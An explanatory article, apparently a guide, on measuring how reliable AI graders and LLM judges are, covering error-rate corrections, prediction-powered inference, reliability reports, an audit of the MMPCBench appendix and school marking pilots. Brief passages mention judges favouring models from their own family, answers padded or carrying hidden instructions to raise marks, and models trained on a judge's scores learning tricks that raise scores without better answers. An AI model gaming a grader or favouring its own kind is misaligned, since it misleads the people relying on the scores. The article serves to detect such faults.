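Here p is the observed rate among n new answers and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ comes from m₀ failing answers, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ passing ones. The full method also adjusts slightly for small samples.

For 10,000 new answers with an observed rate of 70%, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 63%. The 40 failing answers account for about 94% of the variance. Having the AI grader mark a million answers instead would narrow the interval by less than half a percentage point.

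The team would do better to rate more failing answers. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of human ratings:

failing answers / passing answers = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

In this example the ratio is about 1.2, so a team with 200 ratings would want about 110 failing answers and 90 passing ones. The margin of error would fall from 19 points to 13. The rule assumes that both error rates are small, but it also works well here. Lee and colleagues suggest first running a pilot with about ten answers of each kind to get rough error rates. To find enough failing answers, the team can oversample those the AI grader failed and reweight the results.

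Lee and colleagues tested the interval on the win rates of six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and measured its errors with a tenth of the human votes. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but at 18 to 27 points, they were too wide to distinguish chatbots of similar quality.

A team might do better without the AI grader. If the teacher simply rated 200 of the new answers, chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 7 points instead of 19. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction needs fewer human ratings than this. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and the samples are large, the correction wins when:

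θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²

A grader with a q below about 0.85 never meets this condition. A grader with a q of 0.90 meets it when the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and one with a q of 0.95 meets it between 6% and 94%. Lee and colleagues report on a 2026 conference poster that none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough. But people's preferences are hard to predict, and the best current judges may be good enough on questions with objectively correct answers.

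### When the error rates don't carry over

The formula's main advantage is that a team can measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them, even if the new work has a different share of good answers. But the grader must be as likely to pass a good answer in the new work as in the validation set, and as likely to fail a bad one.

A better chatbot may break this assumption because its wrong answers are more convincing. If the grader's specificity fell from 0.50 to 0.40, a chatbot with a true pass rate of 46% would get an observed rate of 76%. Correcting that rate with the old specificity would give 58%.

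Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious failure with real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct one. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen:

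| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −11.5 points | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Formula with Qwen's error rates for both | −21.8 points | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −6.6 points | −64.1 to +34.6 |

The judge rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but under 3% of Qwen's. Correcting Gemma 3's score with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers therefore counted most of those wrongful rejections as real mistakes. The corrected score was worse than the uncorrected one, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

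Fiedler recommends measuring Youden's J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. In biology, J was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen, a clear warning against sharing. In maths the values were close (0.64 and 0.67), yet the shared correction still put Qwen 5.7 points ahead when the models were almost tied. Similar J values therefore don't prove that sharing is safe. The check also uses up much of the saving from sharing, because people must rate answers from every model.

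If a team knows what changes the grader's error rates, it can correct for that. For example, it could measure separate error rates for short and long answers, correct each group's results and average them. This won't correct for causes the team hasn't identified.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects an AI grader's average score without requiring its error rates. People score a random sample of the work, and the AI scores all of it. For each item in the sample, the team subtracts the AI's score from the human score. The team then adds the average of these differences to the AI's average score for the rest of the work.

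In the 200-answer sample, the teacher passed 80% and the AI grader passed 85%, which is 5 points higher. If the grader passes 84% of another 10,000 answers from the same source, we subtract those 5 points and estimate that the teacher would pass 79%. The method also works for marks on a scale.

The sample has to come from the same work as the rest. For the year group with an observed pass rate of 70%, subtracting the 5 points would give 65%, while the correction formula gives 46%. The formula is right if the grader's error rates are the same in this group, because the grader has more chances to pass an answer wrongly when more answers should fail.

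A tuned version, called PPI++, decides how much weight to give the AI grader:

estimate = human average + λ × (AI average on the rest − AI average on the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the AI grader. The best value is the one that gives the smallest variance, about 0.54 in this example. With 200 human ratings and 10,000 more AI-scored answers from the same source, the methods compare as follows:

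| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 5.5 points |
| Correction formula | 10.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.4 points |
| Tuned version | 4.8 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this ordering of the three AI-based methods holds for pass-or-fail verdicts when the samples are large and the grader is imperfect but better than chance. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes as the human-rated sample. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned version, 35 to 44 for the original and 76 to 96 for the correction formula.

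Chen and colleagues don't give an interval width for human votes alone, but the standard formula gives about 24 to 26 points for the 41 to 49 votes in each sample. The AI judges therefore seem to have added nothing here. Both predicted these votes poorly, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

According to the summary of the conference version of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prediction-powered inference is "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of human ratings. A team that can have people rate a random sample of each new batch should generally use the tuned version. The correction formula is for teams that have to reuse old ratings and have good evidence that the error rates haven't changed. In Fiedler's biology test, the tuned version did put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 5, so neither method can be trusted with a very poor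 judge.

### How many human ratings an AI grader can save

The number of human ratings the AI can replace depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the correct ones. However many answers the AI scores, it can multiply the effective number of human ratings by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). For the teacher's grader, ρ² is 0.24, so 200 human ratings combined with the AI's scores give an estimate at most as precise as one from about 263 human ratings alone.

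Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human ratings needed, so a developer that would need 1,000 expert ratings to test a new model will still need at least 500. The saving is often smaller. When a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, ρ² is 0.39 and the developer needs about 610 ratings.

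This matters most to developers of the strongest models, who may have no better model to use as a judge. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving on two benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a developer uses.

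The limit has exceptions. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could cut the number of human ratings needed to a quarter. The reduction could be larger when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. The proof also assumes new human ratings for each model, so a team that reuses old error rates could need fewer, but it would risk the failures that Fiedler found.

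The proof also covers only methods that are right on average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows a small bias in exchange for less random error. It estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps each error rate within a range that is plausible given the human ratings. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human ratings.

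### Estimating the grader's biases by regression

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, use regression to measure a grader's biases and answer the research question in one analysis. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know which of two chatbots answers questions better. Each chatbot answers 50 questions, and both the researcher and an AI grader score every answer from 1 to 10. The regression places each score on a continuous scale:

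position = overall average + effect of the grader + effect of the chatbot

It also estimates the points that divide this scale into the ten marks, because the step from 5 to 6 may be larger than the step from 9 to 10. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts with a rough range of plausible values for each effect and updates that range using the data. In the example, the AI grader is harsher than the researcher, and chatbot A is better than chatbot B.

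This simple version assumes that the AI grader is equally harsh to both chatbots. Suppose it isn't:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's average | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| AI grader's average | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

A simple regression on these marks would put the gap at about 1.5, halfway between the two. Dubois and colleagues add a term for each combination of grader and chatbot, which can show that the AI grader favours chatbot A. A team that trusts the human scores more should report the gap in those scores, 1.0. Other terms can test whether the grader favours long answers or whether some questions are harder than others.

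The regression can also help explain why graders disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which normally suggests that the scores are useless. After the researchers removed each grader's average harshness, alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from some graders being consistently harsher than others. A team with this result could adjust the grader's prompt instead of replacing the grader.

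All these examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method without showing how well it corrects real results. Using the method also takes more statistical skill than using the correction formula, although the researchers provide free software, HiBayes.

### Individual scores

These methods correct averages but not individual scores. In the 200-answer example, correcting the pass rate from 85% to 80% leaves every verdict unchanged. The AI grader still passes 20 answers that should fail and fails 10 that should pass, and the correction doesn't show which ones they are. One in three of the answers the grader failed should have passed, which matters a great deal if each verdict decides a pupil's grade.

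Adjusting every mark by the same amount has a similar limit. If a grader gives every essay one mark too many, subtracting one corrects them all. But if it gives half the essays three marks too many and the other half one too few, the average error is also one mark. Subtracting one would fix the average but leave every essay two marks out. A school can use a corrected average to compare year groups, but to correct a particular pupil's mark, someone has to read the essay.

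## Writing the reliability report

A reliability report gives the evidence about an AI grader to people who didn't help test it, such as a head teacher choosing marking software or a researcher deciding whether to trust a published safety score. If a supplier tells them only that its grader "agrees with experts 85% of the time", they can't tell who the experts were, what work they scored or how often they agreed with one another.

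### What to include

| Contents | What a reader can do with them |
|---|---|
| Intended use, and uses the team advises against | See whether the evidence fits their own case |
| Exact model version, prompt, rubric and settings | Run the same grader again |
| How the team chose the work and the raters, and what it excluded | Judge whether the sample resembles their own work |
| Agreement among people, and between people and the grader, with confidence intervals | Compare the grader with a human marker |
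| Full table of human scores against AI scores | Recalculate any measure and see where the errors fall |
| Results for each score level and group | Find faults that an average hides |
| Repeat, order and manipulation tests | See how easily a score changes |
| Failed or unreadable outputs | Count them as errors if they wish |
| Pass marks, with the date the team set them | Check that the team didn't choose them afterwards |
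| Known limits and an expiry condition | Know when to stop relying on the evidence |

Teams often leave out failed outputs, which can change the result considerably. Suppose a grader returns a valid verdict on 900 of 1,000 answers and matches the raters on 828 of them. Its agreement is 92% if the team excludes the 100 failures and 83% if it counts them as errors. The right figure depends on whether a person will handle the failures in real use, so the reader needs the counts.

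The expiry condition matters because suppliers withdraw and replace models, and a reliability report should expire when the judge model it covers is no longer available. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, faced this problem when it tested whether language models steer home buyers by race. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the group describes the possible loss of its judge model as a significant operational challenge and asks evaluators to plan for a replacement.

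### A specimen report

This specimen is for a school's essay grader. **Every name, date and number in it is invented.**

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Suggests a band from 1 (lowest) to 4 for typed Year 10 history essays. The class teacher decides. Not for exams or other subjects. |
| Grader | ExampleModel 4.1 (12 January version), prompt 7, rubric 3, temperature 0, one essay per chat. Prompt and rubric attached. |
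| Sample | 407 essays drawn at random from 1,150 at four schools. The team adjusted the prompt on 80 others. |
| Exclusions | 7 blank files. |
| Raters | Three history teachers, trained for four hours, who scored blind. The reference band is the median of their three. |
| Two teachers | Same band for 71% of essays (95% interval 67 to 75). Weighted kappa 0.79 (0.75 to 0.83). |
| Grader and one teacher | Same band for 69% (65 to 73). Weighted kappa 0.77 (0.73 to 0.81). |
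| Grader and reference band | Same band for 74% (70 to 78). Weighted kappa 0.81 (0.77 to 0.85). |
| Second-language pupils | 40 essays. Compared with the teachers, the grader was 0.24 bands harsher on these pupils than on others (0.06 to 0.42). |
| Repeat test | Same band in all three runs for 384 of 400 essays (96%). |
| Other tests | Padding raised the band of 5 essays out of 50. Hidden instructions raised none out of 60. No order test, because the grader sees one essay at a time. |
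| Failed outputs | 6 first replies contained no valid band. A second attempt fixed all 6. |
| Pass marks, set on 3 February before rating began | Lower limit of agreement with the reference band at least 65%: passed. Weighted kappa with one teacher less than 0.10 below that of two teachers: passed. Same band in three runs for at least 95%: passed. Second-language gap below 0.15 bands: **failed**. |
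| Known limits | No handwritten work. Too few second-language essays to check each band separately. |
| Expiry | 31 August, or any change to the model, prompt, rubric or type of essay. |
| Decision | Not approved. The team will rate more second-language essays and test again. |

The full table of scores, also invented, goes with it:

| Reference band | AI: 1 | AI: 2 | AI: 3 | AI: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
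| 1 | 40 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 8 | 108 | 23 | 1 | 140 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 | 112 | 10 | 140 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 60 |

The second table shows that the grader put 24 of the 60 best essays too low and 20 of the 60 weakest too high, even though its weighted kappa of 0.81 looks good and its average band is almost the same as the teachers'. A school picking pupils for an advanced class could see from this table that the grader would miss 40% of the best essays.

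The second-language gap might be harmless, since the low end of its interval is 0.06 bands. But the school set the limit in advance, so the grader fails until there is better evidence.

A team that wants a more detailed template could use the 45 questions in *LLJ Cards*.

### Stating which accuracy the figures describe

An agreement rate can describe either the essays in the validation set or all essays like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues make this distinction for tests of AI models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as NIST AI 800-3. They call a model's performance on a fixed set of questions its benchmark accuracy, and its performance on all similar questions its generalized accuracy.

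The two can have the same estimate but different margins of error. If a grader scores n essays k times each, the variances are:

fixed set: W/(nk)

all similar essays: B/n + W/(nk)

W is the average variance between runs on the same essay, and B is the variance between essays. Suppose a grader always matches the teachers on 320 of 400 essays, never matches them on 40, and matches them half the time on the other 40. Its agreement is 85%, W is 0.025 and B is 0.1025:

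| 95% margin of error | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| These 400 essays | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| All similar essays | 3.5 points | 3.2 points |

Most readers want to know how the grader will perform on future essays, so they need the larger margin. Running the grader more times barely reduces it. If a supplier publishes "85%, plus or minus 0.7", the arithmetic is correct, but a school would probably misread the figure.

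Keller and colleagues compared 22 AI models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The researchers also used generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. This gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging the scores did, but required more assumptions.

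The regression also separates consistent errors from erratic ones. A set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small data tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid, but their results on individual questions varied less from run to run on the table task than on the logic task. A grader's report can make the same distinction by giving how many essays the grader always gets wrong and how many it sometimes gets wrong.

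### Official guidance

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of NIST AI 800-2, NIST's best-known guidance on evaluating language models, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The draft guidance is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems.

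The reporting section of the NIST AI 800-2 draft asks evaluators to share details and data and to qualify their claims. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. For an AI grader, this would mean publishing each human score beside the AI's score, with any reasoning the AI wrote.

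More specific advice on judges comes from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026, builds on the NIST draft and refers readers to it for more detail on scoring settings. It is mainly for outside evaluators who run existing tests. The network tells them to:

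- decide explicitly whether to automate the grading at all, since automation favours qualities that a machine can score easily
- validate a judge against human judgments on a representative sample
- check the judge for bias
- keep the judge's logs, along with the model version, provider, prompts and settings
- report uncertainty, for example with confidence intervals.

The document also suggests using several judges or rubrics, measuring their agreement and applying prediction-powered inference. But the network doesn't say how many human ratings are enough, which measure of agreement to use or what result a judge must reach. An evaluator could follow the advice with 30 ratings or with 1,000. The document also excludes the interpretation of results, tests of a model's safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't cover many safety evaluations.

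A team with expensive human ratings should usually tune on a small set and save most of them for the final check. When evaluators adjust prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final result. That rule of thumb would work badly for a validation set. If a school split 400 rated essays this way, it might keep 100 for validation, and its margin of error at 85% agreement would be 7 points, compared with 3.5 if it used all 400. The network adds that the number of items matters more than the percentage.

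The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal from accuracy. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They asked that evaluators report the variation between runs on each task and not present a single run as proof of reliable performance.

Suppose two AI graders each misjudge 20 out of 200 essays on every run. If one always misjudges the same 20, the team may find that those essays are all unusually short and have a person grade short essays. If the other misjudges a different 20 each time, the team can't do this, but a majority vote over several runs may help.

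The researchers also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can distort reliability results more than accuracy results. In a test of customer-service agents, removing tasks with known grading errors made almost every agent look better at predicting its own failures. Anyone writing a report on a grader should therefore state whether the reference ratings were checked for mistakes and how many were corrected.

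NFHA and 17 other organisations asked NIST for separate results for groups that civil rights law protects, and for stricter standards in fields such as housing and education. In NFHA's own study, people who read the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. A team can report this kind of check in one line giving the number of outputs a person read and what they found.

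### An audit of the MMPCBench appendix

Published evaluations often lack basic statistics. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) lists missing statistical tests as a frequent flaw in newer benchmarks for AI agents and recommends a pilot that checks AI judges against people. There seems to be no comparable survey of companies that sell marking software.

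*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence than many benchmark developers publish. It tested whether 14 models notice flaws in questions with pictures, such as a question about the skull paired with a geometric diagram. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer pointed out the flaw. If an answer did, they also scored its diagnosis and remedy from 0 to 2.

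Across the whole benchmark, the three judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70. (Fleiss' kappa measures chance-corrected agreement among three or more raters.) Three graduate students then used the same rubric to score a sample of 180 questions independently:

| What they scored | Agreement among the people (Fleiss' kappa) | Panel and human majority (Cohen's kappa) | Panel matches human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
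| Whether the answer noticed the flaw | 0.79 | 0.77 | 88% |
| Diagnosis | 0.75 | 0.71 | 75% |
| Remedy | 0.72 | 0.67 | 73% |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.71 | 78% |

The panel usually agrees with these students about whether an answer noticed the flaw, but agrees less often about the quality of the diagnosis and remedy. Reporting agreement by task is useful because the overall figure of 78% doesn't show the 15-point difference between tasks.

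Li and colleagues conclude that the panel is reliable enough for large-scale use because its kappas exceed 0.61, where Landis and Koch's "substantial" label begins. That label is arbitrary, and the agreement figures have no confidence intervals, so they look more precise than they are. With 180 answers, the 78% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The margins for diagnosis and remedy are probably larger, since the panel scores these only for answers that point out the flaw. If half the answers did so, the 73% is based on about 90 answers and has a margin of 9 points.

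The kappas for diagnosis and remedy also need an explanation. When two raters agree 75% of the time on a three-point scale, ordinary Cohen's kappa can't exceed about 0.65, because they would agree at least 30% of the time by chance. A weighted kappa could reach the published figure of 0.71, but the researchers don't mention weighting. They also don't explain how they turned the average of three judges' scores into a whole number, or what they did when the three students' scores were all different.

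A reader can't conclude from the panel's 0.70 and the students' 0.76 that the panel is nearly as consistent as the students. The two figures come from different sets of answers, and judges that share a mistake will agree with each other.

The most serious omission is a table of the panel's disagreements with the students. Across the benchmark, the panel found that models noticed 33.2% of the flaws. The kappa of 0.77 suggests that the human-rated sample was more evenly split, because 88% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.76 if half the answers noticed the flaw and 0.73 if a third did. With an even split, very different error rates could all produce 88% agreement:

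| Panel's main error | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share of flaws noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too generous | 0.96 | 0.80 | 17% |
| Neither | 0.88 | 0.88 | 28% |
| Too strict | 0.80 | 0.96 | 38% |

In this table, an answer passes if it identifies the flaw. The error rates are hypothetical, but four numbers from the validation sample would have shown which row was closest to the truth. The published intervals for the models' overall scores are only about 1 to 2 points each way, and they account for the choice of questions but not for systematic errors by the panel.

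The appendix also doesn't report agreement separately for each model. If the 180 answers came evenly from all 14 models, there would be only about 13 from each, too few to tell whether the panel misjudged one model more than another. Smaller differences between models' scores are therefore less certain, but a very large difference is still likely to be real. Qwen3-VL-235B noticed 60.0% of the flaws and GPT-5.2 noticed 28.2%, so the panel's error rates would have to differ greatly between the two models to account for the gap.

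Two of the three judges were also among the 14 models under test, as was a newer model from the third judge's family. To check for favouritism, Li and colleagues compared the judges' diagnosis scores. They note that the GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got their highest scores from Gemini, not from the judge in their own family. But Gemini gave all six models in that comparison their highest scores, so the result shows only that Gemini was lenient.

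The Claude judge scored the five non-Claude models an average of 0.25 points lower than the GPT judge did, but scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.004 lower. The Claude judge may have favoured Sonnet, the GPT judge may have been harsh on it, or one of them may have better recognised a real quality in it. The evidence is weak because it comes from only one Claude model. The effect on the ranking is probably small, because removing judges from a model's own family left the order almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.969).

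The judges also disagreed about remedies in which the model corrected the flaw itself. GPT-5.2 gave these an average of 1.28 out of 2, while Gemini gave them 1.79. This matters most for Qwen3-VL-235B, which corrected the flaw in 37% of its answers, compared with an average of 14%. Separate human scores for these corrections would have shown which judge was closer to the students.

### Obstacles to publishing the evidence

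Companies may not want to reveal a prompt that a competitor could copy. Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that an evaluation is harder for others to scrutinise or build on when its methods, code and data stay private. A company that withholds its prompt can still publish its error rates and the table of scores. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. The hash doesn't reveal the prompt, but an auditor who sees the prompt later can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the company tested.

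Schools have to protect pupils' privacy in the report. If a table shows only one second-language pupil in the top band, classmates may be able to work out who it is and what grade the AI gave them. The school can leave out the essays and merge any cells with fewer than, say, ten pupils. Hiding a single cell isn't enough, because a reader can calculate it by subtracting the others from the total. But merging may hide unfair treatment of a small group, so someone outside the school should see the full table in confidence.

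Publishing test items may let later models learn the answers in training, so the network suggests keeping questions or answers private. NIST has started a programme that uses blind test data, which the developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes it as voluntary, with four planned phases. An exam board could test graders in the same way by keeping a private set of essays with human marks and running each supplier's grader on it.

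Pupils could also use a report to game the grader. They could learn from the specimen that padding sometimes raises a mark. Leaving this out would protect the grader only until pupils discovered the trick themselves, and teachers would not know to look for it. It is better to fix the fault before publishing. If a hidden instruction works on the grader, the team could publish the success rate and give the exact wording only to the supplier and auditors.

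Commercial incentives are harder to deal with. Suppose a grader agrees with teachers 80% of the time, and its supplier tests it on 100 essays in each of five schools. The best of the five results will be about 85% on average, through luck alone. If the supplier publishes only that result, it will mislead customers even though it is accurate for that school. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest when they test their own products. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on tests that someone built, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests.

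Preregistration makes selective publication easier to detect. The supplier records its sample, measures and pass marks with an outside body before testing, then publishes every result. The network describes a stricter version, in which evaluators also review and approve a draft report before they start work with the model. Preregistration can't reveal tests the supplier ran privately beforehand, so the supplier should also state in the report how many versions of the grader it tried.

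Some readers will look at only one number. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to consider non-technical readers, because evaluation results increasingly influence certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. A report can help these readers by starting with counts: "Of every 100 essays, the grader puts 74 in the same band as the teachers, 25 one band out and 1 two bands out." It should then state what the grader is not fit for. Princeton's researchers similarly argue that 90% accuracy may be enough for an AI agent when a person checks its work, but not when nobody does.

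### Tiered disclosure and outside audit

Many of these conflicts become easier to manage if different readers get different amounts of detail:

| Reader | Material |
|---|---|
| Public | One-page report, table of scores with small groups merged, pass marks and all failures |
| Schools or companies considering the grader | Rubric, settings, detailed test results and a way to try the grader on their own work |
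| Auditors, under a confidentiality agreement | Prompt, individual ratings, test items, logs and full results by group |

The public tier has to include the failures. Otherwise a company could meet its obligations by disclosing them only to people who have agreed to keep them confidential.

Several leading AI companies have agreed to give outside evaluators access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how that access can produce useful results. An auditor who sees only the records a supplier has selected can do little more than check the arithmetic. In a better audit, the auditor would draw their own sample of work, have people score it blind and run the grader without the supplier's help.

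The auditor should also compare the published results with the original records. If a supplier had altered 5% of the ratings, checking 60 at random would find at least one altered rating 95% of the time. Detecting deleted records requires a different check, such as comparing the number of ratings with the number of items in the preregistered sample.

An audit is expensive for a small supplier, and a supplier that pays for its own audit may choose a lenient auditor. Schools could instead share the cost through an exam board or regulator, which would choose the auditor and could test several graders on the same private essays.

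## Running a pilot and deciding whether to deploy

A reliability report describes how a grader did on work that a team collected and marked without hurry. Real marking also involves bad scans, late essays, tired teachers and pupils who know that a machine will score them. A pilot tests the grader under those conditions before a whole school, exam or testing programme depends on it.

### Four stages

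A cautious team gives the grader more responsibility in four stages. No standard fixes how long each should last, so these lengths are rough guides for a school or exam board:

| Stage | What it can reveal | Length | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of the rubric on 20 to 30 essays | Criteria that people read differently, and marks the grader can't return | One or two weeks | Teachers still disagree after two rewrites |
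| Run on past work | Low agreement, bunched marks, gaps between groups | Two to six weeks, mostly for human ratings | The grader misses a limit set in advance |
| Parallel marking, in which only human scores count | Bad scans, unfamiliar questions, lost essays, delays at busy times | One full round of marking, preferably a term | Too many serious errors, or marks attached to the wrong pupils |
| Limited live use with free appeals | Changes in how pupils write and how teachers review | Two terms or more | A serious error nobody can explain, or too many successful appeals |

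Texas has a formal version of the first stage for its state school tests, known as STAAR. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how teachers meet to agree on scores for sample answers and record their reasons before the state trains its human scorers and its scoring engine.

Unpublished essays are best for the run on past work, because a language model may have been trained on published samples and their marks. Many AI graders should not advance past this stage. The models in OpRaise's study, which matched the human degree class about half the time, would have failed here without affecting any student's mark.

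During parallel marking, the team should use the scanners, software and timetable it plans to use later, and hide the AI's scores from the markers. It should also compare the number of essays submitted with the number of marks returned. A trial can expose problems unrelated to scoring. After New Jersey trialled its new state tests in autumn 2025, the education department changed the testing dates and the length of the papers, according to NJEA's *NJDOE announces testing times and administration guidance for Spring 2026*.

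In limited live use, the AI's scores count for a small group, such as one year group in one subject. The team needs to name someone who can stop the trial, and it needs to keep enough human markers available to take over. Gibson (2024) reported in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* that people would score all of New Hampshire's elementary and middle school writing tests that year, for the first time in at least five years. The testing company had normally sent 15% to 25% of essays to people, so it already had some trained scorers.

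The same stages work for a grader of chatbot answers, with answers from earlier models as the past work. In the parallel stage, the grader and human reviewers both judge the next model's answers, but only the human verdicts count in deciding whether to release that model.

### How behaviour may change

Pupils have no reason to tailor their writing to the AI grader while its scores don't count, so the first three stages reveal little about whether pupils will game it. Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that an assessment can work well at first and get worse as it influences teaching. If an AI grader rewards long-winded writing, teachers will eventually teach pupils to write that way.

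Students' distrust could also change their behaviour. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) cites research in which many South African and South Korean students distrusted AI graders. Some students might put less effort into work that they think no person will read, and others might appeal more often. Teachers may also read the AI's suggestions less carefully after approving, say, 200 sensible ones.

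A team can look for these changes by having people mark a random sample blind each term. Suppose the AI's average in the autumn is 12.1 out of 20 and the teachers' is 12.0. By summer the AI's has risen to 13.4, but the teachers' only to 12.2. Either pupils have learned what raises the AI's marks, or the grader has changed. Running the autumn essays through the grader again will help to show which, because those essays have not changed.

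Chatbot developers face a faster version of this problem when they train a model on a judge's scores. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including tricks that don't make the answer better. Developers therefore need to check the judge again on answers written after training, even if it did well on earlier ones.

### No More Marking's pilots

No More Marking, a British company that sells assessment services to schools, has used AI judges since 2025. It uses comparative judgement, in which a statistical model converts many pairwise comparisons into a scale. Christodoulou, the company's director of education, and Wheadon, its chief executive, wrote the account of the first year and have an interest in the result.

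In one study, two people agreed on which piece of creative writing was better about 85% of the time, and the AI judges agreed with people 82% to 83% of the time. The researchers also split schools between AI and human judges and followed the same children from one session to the next. The correlations between sessions were "remarkably similar" for the two kinds of judge. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the AI copying individual human verdicts. But a grader that rewarded length could also produce a high correlation, since children who write a lot in one session will probably do so in the next.

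The company recommends a mix of 90% AI and 10% human judgements, which it says lets people see every piece of writing twice. Each piece appears in many comparisons, so if it appears in 20, people judge two of them. Two comparisons are weak evidence about one child's writing, but thousands across all the pieces should expose a general fault in the AI's judgements.

After each assessment, Christodoulou reads the pieces on which people and the AI disagreed most. She finds that most of these disagreements come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting, though a blind review by outsiders would be more convincing. Handwriting also causes problems for the AI, because software has to transcribe it first. A commenter on one of No More Marking's articles, from a school that uses the service, said the school had noticed transcription problems and suspected that they mainly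 affected very young writers. The school kept using the AI judges because the stakes were usually low.

In June and July 2026, the company tried a different system, Double Marker, with 14 secondary schools. Their Year 10 pupils were taking mock exams in GCSE English language and literature. (GCSEs are the national exams that pupils in England take at about 16.) As No More Marking describes it, the system worked as follows:

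1. Pupils wrote by hand in booklets with a barcode on every page, and the schools scanned them.
2. AI judges compared the answers within each school and put them on a scale, for example from 0 to 40.
3. The judges then compared a 20% sample from every school, which put all the schools on one scale.
4. Teachers marked a sample of their own pupils' answers with the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI's marks.
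5. Software adjusted the AI's marks to bring them closer to the teachers' marks, both on average and for individual answers.
6. The system flagged large disagreements for a senior marker, who could override the AI.

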